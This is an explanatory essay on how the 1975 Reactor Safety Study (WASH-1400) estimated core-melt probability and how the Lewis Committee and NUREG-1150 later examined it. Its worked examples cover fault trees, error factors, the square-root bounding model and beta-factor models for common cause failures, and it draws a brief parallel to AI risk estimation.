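# Outside Review of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) by the Lewis Committee and NUREG-1150, and Its Bearing on AI Risk Estimates

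## How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a core melt

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full calculation of how likely a serious accident was at an American nuclear power plant and how much harm it might do. Its main figure was the chance of a core melt, an accident in which the uranium fuel inside a reactor overheats until it melts. The study put this chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. No commercial reactor of the type studied had ever melted its fuel, so the team had to estimate the chance from other evidence. Over the next fifteen years, a committee of outside scientists reviewed the study, and the commission then sponsored a new analysis. People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence also have no past cases to count.

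### An accident without a record

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water carries the heat away to make steam. Operators can stop the splitting almost at once, but the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying. This gives off enough heat to melt the fuel, which melts at about 5,000°F, if cooling fails for long enough.

The Reactor Safety Study distinguished two ways a core melt could begin. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or vessel breaks and the cooling water escapes. A transient is any other disturbance that forces the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of grid power, and each plant had about ten of these a year. Every plant has emergency systems to handle both kinds of event, so the core melts only if those systems also fail.

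When the study appeared, about 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and reactors of the relevant type had accumulated about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a core melt. This record is weak evidence that melts are rare, because even if the true rate were one melt in 70 reactor-years, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 200. Confirming a rate of one in 20,000 from operating experience alone would take many tens of thousands of reactor-years.

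Earlier attempts to get around this had gone badly. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory produced WASH-740, a study of reactor accidents. Congress wanted it for a bill under which the government would help compensate the public after an accident, so Brookhaven looked for an upper limit on the damage. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if the coolant escaped and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock. WASH-740 did not calculate the probability of such an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had polled experts and reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor-year, while conceding that nobody knew the real figure. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a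 short history published by the NRC, reports that some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would encourage the belief that anyone could know it.

Because reactors had grown, a 1965 update raised the estimated death toll of the worst accident to perhaps 45,000. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of such an accident. From very limited operating data, the contractor could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on judgment and partly on failure data, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. AEC staff judged both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

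Disagreements about single components were just as wide. Around 1970 the manufacturer General Electric claimed that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail about once in 400 trillion demands. The AEC's staff thought it would fail once in a thousand. Those figures differ by a factor of about 400 billion, and there was no agreed method for deciding between them.

### Who made the estimate

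In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised him a new study, and by late 1971 its allies in Congress were pressing for one too. Wellock describes mixed motives inside the agency. The AEC's general manager hoped the new report would bury WASH-740, while others wanted a tool for deciding which safety rules mattered. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited the study's director, was uneasy and asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

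Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study as a part-time consultant to the AEC. Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran the project from day to day. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the work started in the summer of 1972, took three years, involved 60 people plus various consultants, and cost about four million dollars. About ten of the staff were AEC employees. The others came from national laboratories, universities and private firms, including Boeing, which supplied specialists in fault trees. Most of them worked at AEC headquarters.

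On paper, Rasmussen ran the study independently, reporting straight to the commissioners and receiving money and a general charter from the AEC but no other direction. But Wellock, drawing on a staff member's notebook from the time, reports that one commissioner, James Ramey, intervened in many aspects of the study and in its staffing until he agreed in May 1973 to let it go ahead in full. Congress abolished the AEC before the study was finished, and the new NRC took it over on 19 January 1975.

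Rasmussen's team could not analyse every plant in the country, so they chose two. Surry Unit 1 is a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Peach Bottom Unit 2 is a boiling water reactor, which lets the water turn to steam inside the reactor vessel. Each was the largest plant of its type then about to start operating. The team used them to represent the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980. They argued that this would tend to overstate the risk, since newer plants had to meet stricter design rules.

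### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team treated a core melt as a sequence of more ordinary events whose frequencies had been recorded. The odds of a fair coin landing heads fifty times in a row can be worked out in the same way, even though nobody has seen it happen, because the odds for one toss are known and the tosses do not affect each other. The team used two kinds of diagram to find the sequences. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward through the success or failure of each safety system. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

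An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose a plant's main cooling pump stops about once in ten years. When it does, two safety systems can cool the core. The first is a pair of backup pumps, either of which is enough alone. The second is a tank of water on higher ground, which drains into the reactor when an operator opens a valve. The fuel melts only if both systems fail.

The backup pump system fails if its electricity supply fails or if both pumps break down, so its fault tree has two branches. Suppose the supply fails once in 1,000 demands, and each pump fails three times in 100. The analyst multiplies the pump probabilities to get the chance that both fail, 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, then adds the two branches to get 0.001 + 0.0009 = 0.0019, or roughly 0.002. (Adding slightly overcounts the cases where both branches occur, but the error is negligible for small probabilities.)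 The tank fails if its valve sticks, at 0.004, or if the operator does not open it in time, at 0.006, for a total of 0.01.

The event tree then puts the two systems in order:

| Backup pumps | Water tank | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Fuel stays cool | 0.1 × 0.998 ≈ 0.1 |
| Fail | Works | Fuel stays cool | 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0002 |
| Fail | Fails | Core melt | 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.000002 |

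The last line gives a chance of two in a million per reactor-year, or one core melt in 500,000 reactor-years. Nobody has seen a core melt at this plant, and the estimate is based on the records of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators.

The multiplication in the last line also assumes that a failure of the pumps does not make a failure of the tank more likely. If the tank's valve is electric and draws on the same supply as the pumps, a single power failure disables both systems. The frequency of a melt then rises fiftyfold, to about one in 10,000, although no component has become less reliable. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Rasmussen's team called it a "common mode" failure and regarded it as the most uncertain area of their work.

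The Reactor Safety Study calculated one sequence for Surry in the same way as the invented example. From experience, it estimated that a plant would lose outside power about 0.2 times a year. Without that power, the auxiliary feedwater system, which provides backup cooling, would fail about 1.5 times in 10,000. The chance that nobody would restore outside power within about an hour, in time to save the core, was 0.2. The product, 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, is six in a million per year. The feedwater figure already allows for one dependence between failures. With outside power available, the system would fail only 0.4 times in 10,000. Without it, some of the pumps need emergency diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared one of those generators.

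The real event trees were much larger than the invented one. Those for Surry alone covered about 130,000 possible sequences. The analysts removed sequences that made no physical sense, such as an electric pump starting after all electric power was lost, and those far less likely than others with the same outcome. To simplify the analysis, they treated each system as either working or failed, and counted doubtful cases as failures. They also assumed that a core either stayed intact or melted completely.

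The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report describes several limits that no simplification could remove. Two competent analysts would probably draw different fault trees for the same system. An analyst also has to stop at some point and assume that the remaining events do not matter, and no one can prove that a tree contains every important path to failure. The team believed that their systematic search made a serious omission unlikely.

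### Medians, means and error factors

The failure rates at the ends of the fault trees were uncertain. A few hundred reactor-years of operation provided too little data on most components, so the team borrowed records from coal and oil plants, chemical works and other industries, and adjusted them for conditions such as radiation and hot steam. They gave each failure rate a range of possible values instead of a single one.

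The median is the middle value, and the truth is as likely to lie above it as below. The mean is the ordinary average. Suppose five engineers estimate how often a valve will stick in a million demands, and their answers are 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The median is 10, but the mean is almost 29 because the one very high answer raises it. An analyst who reports the mean will sound more worried than one who reports the median of the same answers.

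A lognormal distribution is lopsided in this way, but the logarithms of its values form the familiar bell curve. The true rate is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it, and the same holds for any other factor. The distribution suits quantities that cannot fall below zero and that people know only to within a factor of several. Rasmussen's team used it for all their component failure rates.

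The error factor measures how wide the spread is. The upper bound is the median multiplied by the error factor, and the lower bound is the median divided by it. The study's bounds were meant to enclose 90% of the probability, with 5% above and 5% below. A pump with a median failure rate of one in 1,000 and an error factor of 10 would have a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Most of the component rates had error factors of about 3 or 10, and a few had 30.

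For a lognormal distribution with 90% bounds, the error factor also fixes the distance between the mean and the median:

mean = median × exp[½ (ln EF ÷ 1.645)²]

Here EF is the error factor, ln is the natural logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a bell curve in one tail. The mean is 1.25 times the median when the error factor is 3, about 2.7 times when it is 10, and about 8.5 times when it is 30. So someone who widens the bounds because they seem too narrow also raises the mean, even if the median stays the same.

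The team used a Monte Carlo calculation to combine the component ranges into a distribution for the whole system. A computer picked a random value from each component's range, calculated the result, and repeated the process many times. In the report's tables, the medians of the separate accident sequences do not always add up to the median of the total, because medians of skewed distributions do not add the way means do.

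### The headline figure and its bounds

Adding the sequences together gave about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the figure in the report's Executive Summary. Among the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year. Wellock writes that the result surprised even Rasmussen. The AEC's commissioners had approved the full study expecting it to confirm the old one-in-a-million figure, but the draft of August 1974 gave one in 17,000.

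Most of the risk of a melt came from events that regulators had thought minor. At Surry, the largest contributor was pipe breaks equivalent to a hole between half an inch and two inches across, which accounted for about two melts in 100,000 reactor-years. Ruptures of pipes more than six inches wide contributed about a seventh of that. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks contributed little, and the main danger was an ordinary shutdown followed by a failure to remove the decay heat. The probability of that failure was less than two in a million per shutdown, but with ten shutdowns a year it also contributed about two melts in 100,000 reactor-years.

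The Executive Summary gives the one-in-20,000 figure for a core melt without a range. In notes to the graphs that compare nuclear accidents with fires, air crashes and earthquakes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the approximate uncertainty in the probabilities of nuclear events at "factors of 1/5 and 5". A reader might apply these factors to the core-melt figure and get a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000, but the summary does not do so itself. The same notes give separate factors for the size of the consequences.

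### Three ways to check an estimate

The estimate then went through a long series of examinations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1974 | The AEC publishes the draft study |
| October 1975 | The NRC publishes the final study |
| September 1978 | The Lewis Committee, a panel of seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, publishes its review and criticises the error bounds |
| January 1979 | The NRC withdraws its endorsement of the Executive Summary |
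| 1987 | The NRC issues a first draft of NUREG-1150, a new analysis of five plants |
| 1989 | The NRC issues a second draft |
| December 1990 | The NRC publishes the final NUREG-1150 |

These examinations differed in who did them and how much of the work they repeated. In an internal check, the people who made an estimate, or their sponsor's staff, test it. Rasmussen's team did this by comparing its predicted failure rates for two reactor systems with operating records. Each prediction was within about a factor of two of the recorded rate. For the invented plant, an internal check might mean rechecking the arithmetic and confirming that the pumps fail three times in 100.

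In an outside review, people who did not work on the estimate question its assumptions and look for mistakes, but they need not produce a number of their own. The Lewis Committee's report is an outside review, and so are many of the roughly 90 letters of comment on the draft. A reviewer of the invented plant might notice that the pumps and the valve share a power supply and say that the estimate is too low, without calculating by how much.

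An outside re-derivation goes further, because newcomers recalculate all or part of the estimate using their own assumptions. For the invented plant, they would draw their own trees, decide which failure records to trust, and calculate their own melt frequency. A result close to two in a million would be some evidence that the first answer did not depend on one team's choices. A large gap would show that the answer did depend on such choices, but not which team was right.

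NUREG-1150 is harder to classify. It was a new calculation, which no reviewer had supplied, but the agency that had published the original study also sponsored this one.

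## Safety systems that fail together: the square-root method

The Reactor Safety Study's multiplications are correct only if the failures are independent. At the invented plant, one shared power supply raised the chance of a core melt fiftyfold. An analyst who notices such a link can draw it on the fault tree. Other shared causes are harder to foresee, such as a bad batch of parts or a maintenance crew making the same mistake on several machines. Rasmussen's team had to estimate the effect of these links without knowing what they were. Their method probably angered critics more than any other probability calculation in the study.

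### Why redundancy depends on independence

Engineers build redundancy into a plant by installing several systems that can do the same job, so that the plant survives the loss of any one of them. The Lewis Committee's review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), illustrates the value of redundancy with an accident that needs three separate failures, each with a chance of one in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of the accident is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

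Nobody could measure a chance of one in a million directly, but each of the three failures happens often enough to study. The plant also gives plenty of warning. In 10,000 trials each system would fail about 100 times, and any given pair would fail together about once, while the chance of the full accident would still be only about 1%. (The committee wrote of 10,000 occurrences of the first two failures, but on its own figures the number should refer to trials.)

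Now suppose that some shared cause disables all three systems once in 10,000 trials. The chance of the accident rises about a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Yet each system fails only slightly more often, about 101 times in 10,000 trials instead of 100. No amount of data on each system separately would reveal the problem. The accident also comes with less warning, because all three systems now fail together about as often as any given pair did before. Adding a fourth system would not help if the same cause disabled it.

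The committee used two examples from aircraft. When a baggage door failed on a DC-10, the floor between the passenger and baggage compartments buckled, and the plane's hydraulic lines ran along that floor. A Boeing 747 that struck the runway lights at San Francisco lost two of its three hydraulic systems but landed safely because its designers had kept the third well apart from the others.

Lewis and colleagues also doubted that the study had looked for shared causes in enough places. Rasmussen's team had argued that common cause failures should be considered throughout the analysis instead of as a separate item, but in practice the team considered them only on event trees it had already selected for other reasons. The committee accepted that a shared cause matters only if it leads to a core melt, and so must lie on a tree that ends in one. But it pointed out that the study had kept only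 the trees that ordinary analysis showed to have an appreciable chance of ending that way. An analyst might drop a sequence because it needed three unlikely failures in a row, even though a shared cause could make all three likely at once.

### How the square-root model worked

Rasmussen's team called their method the "square-root bounding model". It starts from the fact that the real system is too complicated to calculate, so the analyst has to use simplified models of it. Each model M gives a failure probability, P(M). The analyst then judges how likely each model is to be the right one, Q(M), and takes the weighted average:

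P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

For example, an analyst might be 90% confident in a model where a system fails once in 1,000 demands, and 10% confident in one where it fails once in 100. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or about one in 500. The committee did not object to this step, provided that the models cover every possibility and do not overlap.

A complete set of models was too hard to build, so the team built two. One was meant to give the lowest plausible failure probability and the other the highest. The team chose both by engineering judgment. They then assumed that the true probability followed a lognormal distribution and that the two bounds lay at equal distances on either side of its middle. On a lognormal curve, the middle is halfway between the bounds when one counts in powers of ten. This halfway point is the geometric mean, the square root of the two bounds multiplied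 together:

P = √(P_lower × P_upper)

With bounds of one in 10,000 and one in 100, the formula gives one in 1,000. The ordinary average of the same bounds is about one in 200.

The geometric mean is defensible when someone knows a quantity only to within a few powers of ten and has no reason to think it nearer one end than the other, because the ordinary average would fall near the top of the range. The choice makes little difference when the bounds are close. For bounds of 1 and 4 in 1,000, the geometric mean is 2 in 1,000 and the ordinary average is 2.5 in 1,000. The geometric mean becomes a problem when the bounds are far apart and one of them is not credible.

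### Three control rods

Control rods absorb neutrons, and pushing them into the core stops the splitting of atoms. Engineers call a rapid insertion of all the rods a scram. For the boiling water reactor, the team wanted to estimate the chance that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. Any one rod had a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of failing.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
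| Lower-bound model | The rods fail independently | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹² |
| Upper-bound model | When one rod fails, all of them fail 1% of the time | 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ |
| Geometric mean (the study's answer) | True value lognormal, bounds symmetrical | √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹ |
| Ordinary average | True value on a normal bell curve, bounds symmetrical | (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The study's answer was one in a billion. The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about one in two million, which the committee rounded to 10⁻⁶. The two answers differ by a factor of 500 because of a choice of curve for which there was no evidence. Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They saw no reason to think that the true value followed a lognormal distribution, or that the upper-bound model was as far above the middle as the lower-bound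 model was below it.

Most of the error came from the lower bound. The team said that the 1% figure in the upper-bound model had some experimental basis, but the lower-bound model assumed that rods of the same design, in the same reactor, never fail for a shared reason. The committee called its result absurdly low and said it had no bearing on the real chance that a shutdown would fail. Yet the square root gives both bounds equal influence. If the lower bound were 100 times smaller, the study's answer would fall tenfold, while the ordinary average would barely change.

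The flaw is easier to see with four rods instead of three. The lower bound drops to 10⁻¹⁶, but the upper bound stays at 10⁻⁶ because in that model the fourth rod fails along with the others. The method then gives 10⁻¹¹, a hundredfold improvement, although the only model supported by any evidence shows no improvement.

The weighted average that the method started from also provides a check on the answer. If the two models were the only possibilities, the average would be one in a billion only if an analyst were 99.9% sure that the rods were fully independent. An analyst who gave the upper-bound model a 10% chance of being right would get one in 10 million, which is 100 times higher.

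Assuming a lognormal distribution does not justify the figure either, because the geometric mean of the bounds is the distribution's median, while the weighted average is its mean. If the two bounds enclose 90% of the probability, as the study's bounds were meant to, the error factor is 1,000. By the formula in the previous section, the mean is then almost 7,000 times the median, or about seven in a million. This is above the upper bound because such a wide distribution has a very long upper tail.

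The team also used the square-root method for earthquakes. NRC staff were still defending the control-rod calculation when the committee met. Lewis and colleagues thought this calculation had caused such an uproar because it was mathematically well defined, so critics could prove it wrong, though they did not think it mattered more to the study's conclusions than other calculations did. Most other disputes about the study depended on judgment, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

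### A shutdown system that had already failed

The committee thought the team could probably have done better, and cited a later analysis by another part of the NRC's staff as an example. That analysis started from a failure at Kahl, a US-designed boiling water reactor in Germany, where a test showed that the shutdown system did not work. Operators had fitted new relays, the electrical switches that must spring open to trigger a scram when the current is cut. The relays stuck because the manufacturer had not properly cured their plastic coating. Every new relay had the same defect, so having several of them gave no protection.

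The NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience at American and foreign plants, or about 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. A broken shutdown system does harm only if the reactor needs it before someone finds the fault. Lewis and colleagues assumed that operators test the system every month, so that a fault lasts two weeks on average before a test reveals it. The chance that the system is out of order at any given moment is then

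(1 ÷ 659) × (2 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.00006

or about six in 100,000. This is also the chance that it fails when the reactor needs it. With six significant transients a year, the rate the committee assumed, a reactor would have about one chance in 3,000 each year of needing a scram and not getting one.

The committee said that six in 100,000 was four to five times the study's estimate. Measured against six in 100,000, the AEC staff's figure in the dispute of around 1970 was about 17 times too high, and General Electric's was too low by a factor of more than 20 billion.

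The committee acknowledged that the Kahl event might have been a chance example from a large set of very rare events, but noted that a similar relay problem had appeared at the Monticello plant in the United States, where tests caught it before the reactor started operating. At 90% confidence, one failure in 659 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate between about 20 times lower and five times higher than the observed rate. The study's estimate lies within that range, so the record is evidence, but not proof, that the study was too optimistic about shutdown failures.

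The study's estimate here was wrong by a factor of only four or five, though its control-rod figure was 500 times below the ordinary average. Lewis and colleagues did not explain the difference, but the two factors measure different things. The factor of 500 compares two ways of averaging the same bounds for three particular rods. The factor of four or five concerns the whole shutdown system, which has more than 100 rods and can also fail through its relays, as it did at Kahl. If six in 100,000 is four to five times the study's estimate, that estimate must have been between 1.2 and 1.5 in 100,000, which is more than 10,000 times the figure for the three rods. Nearly all of it must have come from other groups of rods or other parts of the system, so the figure for one group could be badly wrong without changing the total much.

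### Bounds instead of a single number

Where data are scarce and the theoretical uncertainty is this large, the committee advised analysts to state an upper and a lower bound rather than a single number, and to test how far the bounds move when they change the method of calculation. They should then carry both bounds through the rest of the analysis to see whether the uncertainty affects the conclusion. Bounds that are too wide are useless, and the committee gave the lower-bound model for the rods as an example.

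An analyst might assume that one rod failure in 10,000 spreads to all the others, rather than that the rods fail completely independently. This raises the lower bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ and narrows the range from a factor of a million to a factor of 100. The analyst then puts the upper bound, 10⁻⁶, into the event tree. The uncertainty about the rods does not matter if the frequency of a core melt hardly changes, but if it changes a great deal, testing the rods is a good use of money.

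The drawback of this advice is that a study carrying bounds through every doubtful step ends with a range for the core-melt frequency, possibly a very wide one. If Rasmussen's team had followed the advice, they could not have printed one in 20,000 in the Executive Summary without qualification.

Lewis and colleagues also suggested relying less on calculation. They argued that the main protection against common cause failures should be to deal with the events that start them, most of which are known. Their list included fires, earthquakes, floods, storms, explosions, sabotage, large electrical failures and human error. If engineers defend a plant well against each of these and can put an upper limit on the remaining risk, it matters much less how they calculate hidden links. But a badly cured coating, the cause of the failure at Kahl, is not obviously on the list. The committee discussed design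 defects and poor quality control elsewhere in its report, and said it did not know how much they added to the chance of a core melt.

### The beta-factor model

Analysts replaced the square-root method with models that estimate the shared part of the failure rate directly. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which the American engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the mid-1970s. It divides the failures of a component into those that affect it alone and those whose cause also disables its twins. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If Q is the total chance that one component fails, the chance that two identical components both fail is approximately

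P = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers two independent failures that happen to coincide.

At the invented plant, each backup pump failed three times in 100, and the chance that both failed was 0.0009. If one pump failure in ten has a shared cause, β is 0.1, a value analysts have often used when they had little data. The shared term is then 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, and the independent term is 0.027² ≈ 0.0007. The total is about 0.0037, four times the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the shared term. Adding the 0.001 chance of a power failure gives 0.0047 for the whole backup system. The frequency of a core melt rises from about two to about five per million reactor-years.

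The study's upper-bound model for the control rods was already a beta-factor model, with β set at 1%. Used alone, it gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three rods fail together. Rasmussen's team averaged this better model with one that assumed no shared causes of failure.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component, so adding a third or fourth pump barely lowers the estimated chance that all of them fail. In practice, a shared cause sometimes disables two pumps but not the third. The multiple Greek letter model, introduced in the 1980s, accounts for this by adding a further fraction for each extra component. If β is 0.1 and half of the shared causes that disable two pumps also disable the third, the chance that a shared cause disables all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.0015, instead of 0.003. The alpha-factor model, introduced later in the decade,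 uses the fractions of recorded failure events that involved one component, two components, three and so on. Analysts can estimate these fractions more directly from plant records.

NUREG-1150, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), includes beta-factor analyses for pumps and valves based on Fleming's data, and models from the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body. The analysts put common cause failures into the fault trees as separate events, so they could remove these events and recalculate to see how much of the result depended on them. Nobody could do the same with the control-rod figure of one in a billion, because the square root had merged the shared and independent failures into one number.

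Beta factors still depend on judgment, because an analyst has to decide from the records which past failures had a shared cause and whether a cause found at one plant could occur at another. Analysts also usually apply beta factors only to sets of similar components, such as a row of identical pumps. A link between different systems, like the one between the invented plant's pumps and its tank valve, enters the calculation only if an analyst notices it and draws it on the tree.

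## How the study's error bounds were derived and why they were too narrow

Rasmussen's team carried ranges through most of their calculation and ended with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, which puts the chance of a core melt between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000 per reactor-year. The Lewis Committee was sure this range was too narrow.

### From component ranges to a factor of 5

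Multiplying uncertain quantities widens the range. The invented plant's melt frequency of two in a million was the product of three numbers: how often the main pump stops, how often the backup pumps then fail, and how often the water tank fails too. Suppose these have error factors of 3, 3 and 10. If all three true values lay at their upper bounds, the melt frequency would be 3 × 3 × 10 = 90 times the median. It is unlikely that all three estimates are that far off in the same direction, so the 90% range of the product is narrower. For independent lognormal quantities, the rule is

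ln EF = √[(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + (ln EF₃)²]

which gives an error factor of about 16. The melt frequency then lies between about one in 8 million and one in 31,000.

Adding estimates, by contrast, reduces the relative uncertainty. Suppose a plant has ten equally likely accident sequences, each with an error factor of 10. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the total has an error factor of only about 3.

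The team's Monte Carlo calculation handled both effects at once. For Surry, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives an error factor of about 3 for melts that start with a small pipe break, the largest contributor, and about 10 for those that start with a medium-sized break. In both cases, most of the spread came from uncertainty about how often pipes break. Such a calculation could plausibly give a factor of 5 for the total.

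But the errors cancel only if they are independent, just as multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. If the records borrowed from other industries made valves in general look too reliable, the estimated probability of every sequence involving a valve would be too low. In the example of the ten sequences, if all ten shared the same error, the error factor of the total would stay at 10.

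The main report describes the error bars on the frequencies of radioactive releases as 90% confidence limits, like the bounds on the component rates. The factor of 5 appears in the notes to the graphs in the Executive Summary, which describe it as an approximate uncertainty and give no percentage. If it also marks a 90% band, the ends of the band are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the team saw about one chance in 20 that the true melt frequency was above one in 4,000. But a Monte Carlo calculation can reflect only the uncertainties that analysts put into it, so the band did not widen if they gave a doubtful number no range or drew a tree wrongly.

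### Thin data and unlabelled judgments

Lewis and colleagues found that the study team had sometimes derived a whole distribution from a few data points. When failures are rare, even good records leave the failure rate uncertain. If a set of identical pumps has failed three times, the 90% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about a quarter of the observed rate to 2.6 times that rate. This range accounts only for chance, and assumes that the records come from the right pumps under the right conditions. When the team borrowed records from other industries, an engineer also had to judge whether, for example, a valve from a chemical works would behave the same way in a reactor accident.

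The committee accepted the team's use of these records because it thought that borrowing data from other industries was better than relying on the much smaller nuclear record, and that nothing better was available. But it criticized the study's handling of uncertainties this large, which it said had to be carried through the whole calculation. It suggested re-examining pipe failure rates, for which the estimates spanned several powers of ten.

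Where the team had no records, they used the judgment of engineers. Lewis and colleagues considered this necessary and appropriate, and compared it with betting on horses, where the starting odds match the results remarkably well over many races. The judgments concerned single steps rather than the overall chance of a core melt, and mostly came from people with experience of similar events.

The exception was a step that nobody had experience with, such as the rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core. The team estimated the chance of a rupture at one in 10 million per year. By their own figures, the true chance would have to be at least 100 times higher to affect the chance of a melt at Surry.

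The committee was more annoyed that the study did not clearly distinguish numbers based on judgment from those that were measured or came from models. Readers who cannot identify the judgments cannot test how much the result depends on them, though poor labelling does not make the estimate itself wrong.

The models were also uncertain. To work out whether a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama could have led to a core melt, the team needed the probability that certain valves would still be working at a given time after the fire began. They assumed that the failure times followed an exponential distribution and set its average equal to the one observed failure time. Lewis and colleagues saw no prior reason to think this model was right. Even if it was, the 90% confidence interval for the true average, based on a single observation, runs from a third of the observed time to about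 20 times that time.

The committee thought the same exponential curve extremely dubious for repair times, because any repair takes some minimum time. If repairs take three hours on average, the curve implies that crews finish one in 20 within about nine minutes. The committee expected that most models would not give wildly different answers, but wanted the team to estimate the uncertainty from choosing one model over another.

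### Two plants standing for a hundred

The team applied their results for Surry and Peach Bottom to 98 other reactors without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of a device at Peach Bottom that automatically stopped the recirculation pumps, which circulate water through the core, if the control rods failed to go in. The device cut the calculated chance of a melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of 10, but many reactors did not have it in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.

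By the study's own figures for Peach Bottom, failed shutdowns contributed about one melt per 100,000 reactor-years and failures to remove decay heat about two, for a total of about three. Without the device, failed shutdowns would contribute ten and the total would be twelve, or roughly one melt per 8,000 reactor-years. A single missing device would therefore raise the estimate fourfold, almost as much as the factor of 5 allows.

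Differences between plants could also lower the risk. At Surry, one possible accident would begin with the failure of two valves in series that were meant to keep high-pressure water out of a low-pressure pipe. The team calculated that testing the valves separately every month would make this about 20 times less likely. The committee said that the plants with this weakness had dealt with it by 1978.

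Rasmussen's team had argued that using Surry and Peach Bottom would overstate the risk. Engineers began designing both plants in 1966, while design of the hundredth plant began in 1971, after the AEC had tightened its rules. But Surry and Peach Bottom were the 24th and 34th large plants to start up, so the argument does not cover the older plants. It also addresses only the direction of the error, not its size. The team did allow for differences in weather and population between sites, but these affect the harm from an accident, not the chance of a core melt.

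The extra uncertainty is largest in an estimate of the risk at one particular plant. It is smaller for the average of 100 plants, because some of the differences between plants cancel. But the team had analysed only one plant of each type, which is too few to show how much plants vary.

### Errors that stopped partway

In principle, the team's method required them to give every probability an error range and carry it through to the final result. Lewis and colleagues gave three examples where the team had not done so. One was the control-rod calculation, where the square-root method had hidden a million-fold disagreement between two models. The others were some of the ways the containment building could fail, and the biological effects of radiation. Only the control-rod calculation affects the chance of a melt, while the other two affect how much harm a melt would do.

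The rule for combining error factors gives an idea of how much an omitted uncertainty matters. It works for an extra source of error that multiplies the whole result and is independent of the others:

| Error factor of the omitted source | Combined with the study's factor of 5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 17 |

Omitting a single large source of uncertainty can make the error band far too narrow, although small omissions hardly change it. If the differences between plants amounted to a factor of 5 on their own, including them would double the overall error factor.

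### Faults that made little difference

The study team had fitted lognormal curves to nearly all their data, and some of the fits were poor. Some of the data did not look lognormal at all, and in other cases all the points lay on one side of the curve. The committee still accepted the lognormal curve as a reasonable summary of most of the data, and thought that none of the fits it had seen was likely to mislead by more than a factor of two, or at most three. The team had also reported that the exact shape of the curve made little difference when the ranges were this wide. The choice of curve had mattered for the control rods because the team had no data to fit there, only two widely different models.

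Another fault was a procedure called probability smoothing. The team sorted accidents into categories by the size of the radioactive release, nine for Surry and five for Peach Bottom. Because they could not be sure each accident was in the right category, they added 10% of each category's probability to the categories on either side. At Surry, the most likely kind of melt had a probability of about 40 in a million per year. The next larger category of release had a probability of less than one in a million before smoothing and six in a million after, most of which came from the neighbouring category.

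Lewis and colleagues called the smoothing procedure "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", but it raised the overall risk estimate only slightly. They remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. Readers cannot tell from a list of mistakes whether a study is too optimistic, since some mistakes, like this one, exaggerate the danger.

### "5 is too small"

Lewis and colleagues wrote that they could not produce an alternative to the factor of 5 in the short time available, "but we can, and do, feel that 5 is too small". In their findings, they concluded that the error bounds on the probabilities of accident sequences were, in general, "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. They also could not determine whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low.

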